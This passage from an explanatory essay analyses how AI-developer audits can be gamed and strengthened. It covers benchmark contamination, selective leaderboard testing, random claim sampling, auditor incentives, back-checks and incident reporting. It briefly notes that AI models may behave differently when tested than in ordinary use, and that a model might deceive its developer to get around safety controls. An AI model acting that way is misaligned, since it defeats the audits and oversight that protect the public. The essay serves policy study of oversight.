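The faulty tests increased the advantage of earlier exposure, although reuse did not cause the faults. A model trained on the accepted answer could pass, while one that gave a different correct answer would fail. Such exposure can happen without cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include public problems and their solutions. A rising score can then mean either better ability or greater familiarity with the test.

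*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one to produce a public ranking of models. Some large developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

Choosing the best of many results inflates the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores of 27 such versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain would be genuine. The leaderboard's operators also disputed parts of the analysis. Neither benchmark carried a penalty for false claims, so the evidence is about how well a reused test detects problems,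 not directly about deterrence.

An auditor who asks the same questions every year could face the same problem as SWE-bench, even if the questions stay unpublished. The developer can usually record any questions the auditor sends to a model on the developer's computers, so it may have the whole test by the second audit.

The auditor can run the model on separate computers or write new questions each time. New questions make it harder to compare results between years, so keeping some old ones would help. If a model scored 90 percent on last year's questions and 75 percent on new ones of equal difficulty, the 15-point gap would roughly measure how much the old questions now overstate the model's performance.

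### A fixed list or a random draw

Auditors can rarely test every claim. A developer might make 40 safety claims when its auditor has time to check only eight a year. If the auditor checks the same eight each time, it will never test a false claim among the other 32. After an audit or two, the developer will know which claims won't be checked, just as companies in Ecuador knew that the tax authority could check their revenue more easily than their costs.

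If the auditor draws eight claims at random each year, every claim has a 0.2 chance of selection. With a detection probability of 0.7, the auditor finds a particular false claim with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 in any one year. The chance of finding it within three years is

1 − (1 − 0.14)³ = 0.36.

A developer with one false claim still has almost a two-in-three chance of getting through three audits. A developer with more false claims is more likely to be caught. If five of its 40 claims are false, the auditor has about a 54 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year.

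This calculation treats every check as a fresh chance to find the problem. But the developer may have hidden it where the auditor's method can never find it. If that is true of 30 percent of false claims, and the auditor always finds the others when it checks them, the chance of discovery within three years drops only slightly, to 0.34, but the chance within ten years drops from 0.78 to 0.62. Auditors therefore need to vary their methods as well as their choice of claims.

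The auditor could also draw claims without repetition, covering all 40 in five years. The chance of finding a false claim within three years would rise to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. But once the auditor had checked a claim, the developer would know it was safe from further checks, much as OSHA's rules protected factories from another planned inspection for two years. If the auditor reserved a couple of places each year for claims it had already checked, those claims would still be at some risk of another check.

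Giving every claim the same chance of selection would also be hard to defend when some claims matter much more than others. Gujarat's extra random inspections achieved little partly because they missed the worst polluters. If ten of the 40 claims concern the most dangerous capabilities, the auditor could draw four of the eight it checks from that group. Each of the ten would then have a 0.4 chance of selection, and each of the other 30 a chance of about 0.13.

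A developer can also claim less to avoid being caught. Public bodies in Chile moved away from auctions after audits, probably because auctions gave auditors more steps to check. Similarly, an AI developer could stop promising to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and promise "a risk-based approach" instead. An auditor would find it much harder to show that the developer had broken the second promise.

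The Illinois act may unintentionally encourage developers to replace testable claims with vague ones, because it fines developers that break their own plans. The act requires the plan to cover ten topics and the developer to publish a justification for any material change. But the plan only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, which leaves room for vague wording. An auditor could reveal this change by reporting how many of the previous year's testable claims had disappeared.

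### Known dates and old records

A developer audited every year will know roughly when to expect the next audit, which matters a great deal for some claims. The developer could run an expensive safety filter at full strength during the auditor's visit, much as Arizona's kitchens apparently fixed problems just before a video inspection. It would have more trouble rewriting a year of access records, test results and staff messages so that they all agreed.

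If a developer claims that its monitoring system always runs, the auditor can choose several past days at random and ask for the logs, even on an announced visit. If the system was off on 20 percent of days, a random sample of five days has a 0.67 probability (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one of those days. Sampling ten days raises the probability to 0.89. This works only if the developer's staff can't alter the logs, and the Illinois act has no specific rule about that.

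Yearly audits also leave long gaps during which a system can change. An Illinois developer must publish a safety summary with each new model, but it could release a model and replace it before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic deep reviews of slower-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. Findings would lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer held.

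If major releases triggered a review and minor updates didn't, a developer would gain by calling a major release a minor update. Someone other than the developer should decide what counts as a major change. Under the Illinois act, the developer's own plan describes how it decides when a modified model needs new disclosures.

### Paying and replacing auditors

An auditor with a flat fee can still lose money by criticising a client. For example, it might make $500,000 a year in profit from a developer and expect a 90 percent chance of keeping the work after a clean report, but 50 percent after a critical one. A critical report would then cost it 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000 in expected profit next year. The laws in Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result but leave this incentive in place.

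Randomly assigning auditors, as Gujarat's reform did, would probably be as hard to do for AI developers as for large American companies. The reform's central fund for paying auditors looks easier to copy. The Illinois act already charges large developers for the state's cost of administering it, so the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

Without a change of this kind, a developer could hire several firms for private reviews and appoint the most lenient for the official audit. This would resemble the selective testing on Chatbot Arena, but with the developer choosing among auditors instead of models. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

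Neither the Illinois act nor AB 1405's independence standards limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer, though the state agency can add to AB 1405's standards. Rotation would bring in a new perspective, as it did in Florida's restaurants, but AI systems take much longer to understand than a kitchen. Rotation would also do little for independence if the developer picked each new auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. An outside body could instead choose a new auditor each year to join the experienced team.

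### Repeating the auditor's tests

None of the three state laws requires anyone to repeat an auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the American accounting board to oversee AI auditors, with powers such as withdrawing accreditation. AB 1405 makes auditors keep their supporting documents for ten years, which would help such a body review their files. But that review might not detect invented results unless someone repeated the tests.

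Back-checks could be easier for AI than for Gujarat's wastewater, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and the software around it, and a second team could repeat the test months later. The copy has to include the developer's filters and instructions, since these affect the model's answers. It also has to be secure, because a thief could use it. The Illinois act requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report but not a copy of the tested system.

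Results will differ slightly from one run to the next. If a model's true refusal rate is about 98 percent, and the auditor and the back-checker each send it 1,000 comparable dangerous requests, their results should differ by no more than about 1.2 percentage points in 95 out of 100 cases. If the auditor reported 98 percent and the back-checker found 90, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. However, repeating the same test would not expose a developer that had adapted to it.

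### What incident reports can reveal

Incident reports could measure outcomes independently of the audits. In Illinois, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state will also accept reports from the public and produce yearly totals from 2029.

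The definition leaves out many events that would help to judge safety. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A cyber break-in by an AI agent would usually count only if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring cite recent breaches involving AI agents as one reason for growing concern about safety, yet similar events could be missing from the Illinois totals.

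Developers will also write many of the reports themselves. An audit could therefore change how many incidents they report without changing how many occur, as with American employers' injury logs. Victims of a breach can provide some check by reporting it themselves, and the act protects employees who disclose violations.

Even with perfect reporting, serious incidents may be too rare to show whether audits work. If audits cut the industry's average from two incidents a year to one, the chance of a year with none would rise from 14 to 37 percent. One year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence of improvement. Regulators could also count near misses, such as attacks that a safeguard blocked. But a developer with better monitoring will notice more of these, so a higher count could be a sign of progress.

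### Where the comparison is weak

There are far fewer leading AI developers than restaurants or factories. If a regulator randomly chose three of the six companies in the White House accord for a new type of audit, there would be 20 possible groups of three, so the chosen companies would all rank above the other three by luck alone one time in 20. A trial this small could detect only a very consistent effect. But a regulator could audit all six companies every year. Like large banks, they would then learn from the audits themselves rather than from the gaps between them.

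When AI models change quickly, an auditor's notes on last year's model soon become less useful, and a trick that got that model through an audit may fail with a new one. By contrast, the British tax authority could for years use what it had learned about a pension, because the pension hardly changed. After a major change, the developer probably has the advantage, since its own staff built the new system.

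Giving auditors useful access also takes preparation, such as setting up secure accounts and computing power, so surprise visits that work for restaurants would often fail at AI companies. Auditors could still wait until they arrive to choose whom to interview.

Many safety claims are also judgements about what could happen. A fish seller knows whether there is hake in the cooler, but a developer may honestly believe that its model can't help with a weapon and be wrong. Such a developer isn't lying, so penalties can't deter it from lying, though they may make it test more carefully. An audit then helps mainly by finding the mistake, as some Norwegian tax audits probably did. AI models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so even an honest developer and a careful auditor can reach the wrong conclusion.

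### Evaluators who stay

Evaluators who work inside a company all year could deal with some of these difficulties. They would already have access when a system changed, and the company would have no unmonitored days like the ones between readings at some American air monitors.

The risk is that permanent evaluators will search less carefully as they come to know and like the staff. They could still find more than a yearly auditor if they check often enough. In the example with 40 claims, an embedded evaluator who tests two random claims a month has a 0.05 chance of testing a particular claim each month. Even if familiarity lowers the detection probability from 0.7 to 0.4, the chance of finding that false claim within a year is

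1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.4)¹² = 0.22,

compared with 0.14 for the yearly audit. The embedded evaluator does worse only if the detection probability falls below about 0.25. But this evaluator makes 24 checks a year instead of eight, and the calculation again assumes that each check is a fresh chance. If familiarity creates a lasting blind spot, more checks by the same person may not help.

The company may also control what an embedded evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant confidential access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. If the company can end the contract at any time, the evaluator may be more cautious than a yearly auditor with a legal right of access.

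Embedded evaluators and visiting auditors could also work together. The embedded team would know where the system had changed since the last audit, and the visitors could check whether that team had begun to overlook problems. The visitors should choose which claims to sample before they read the embedded team's conclusions, so that those conclusions don't influence the choice.
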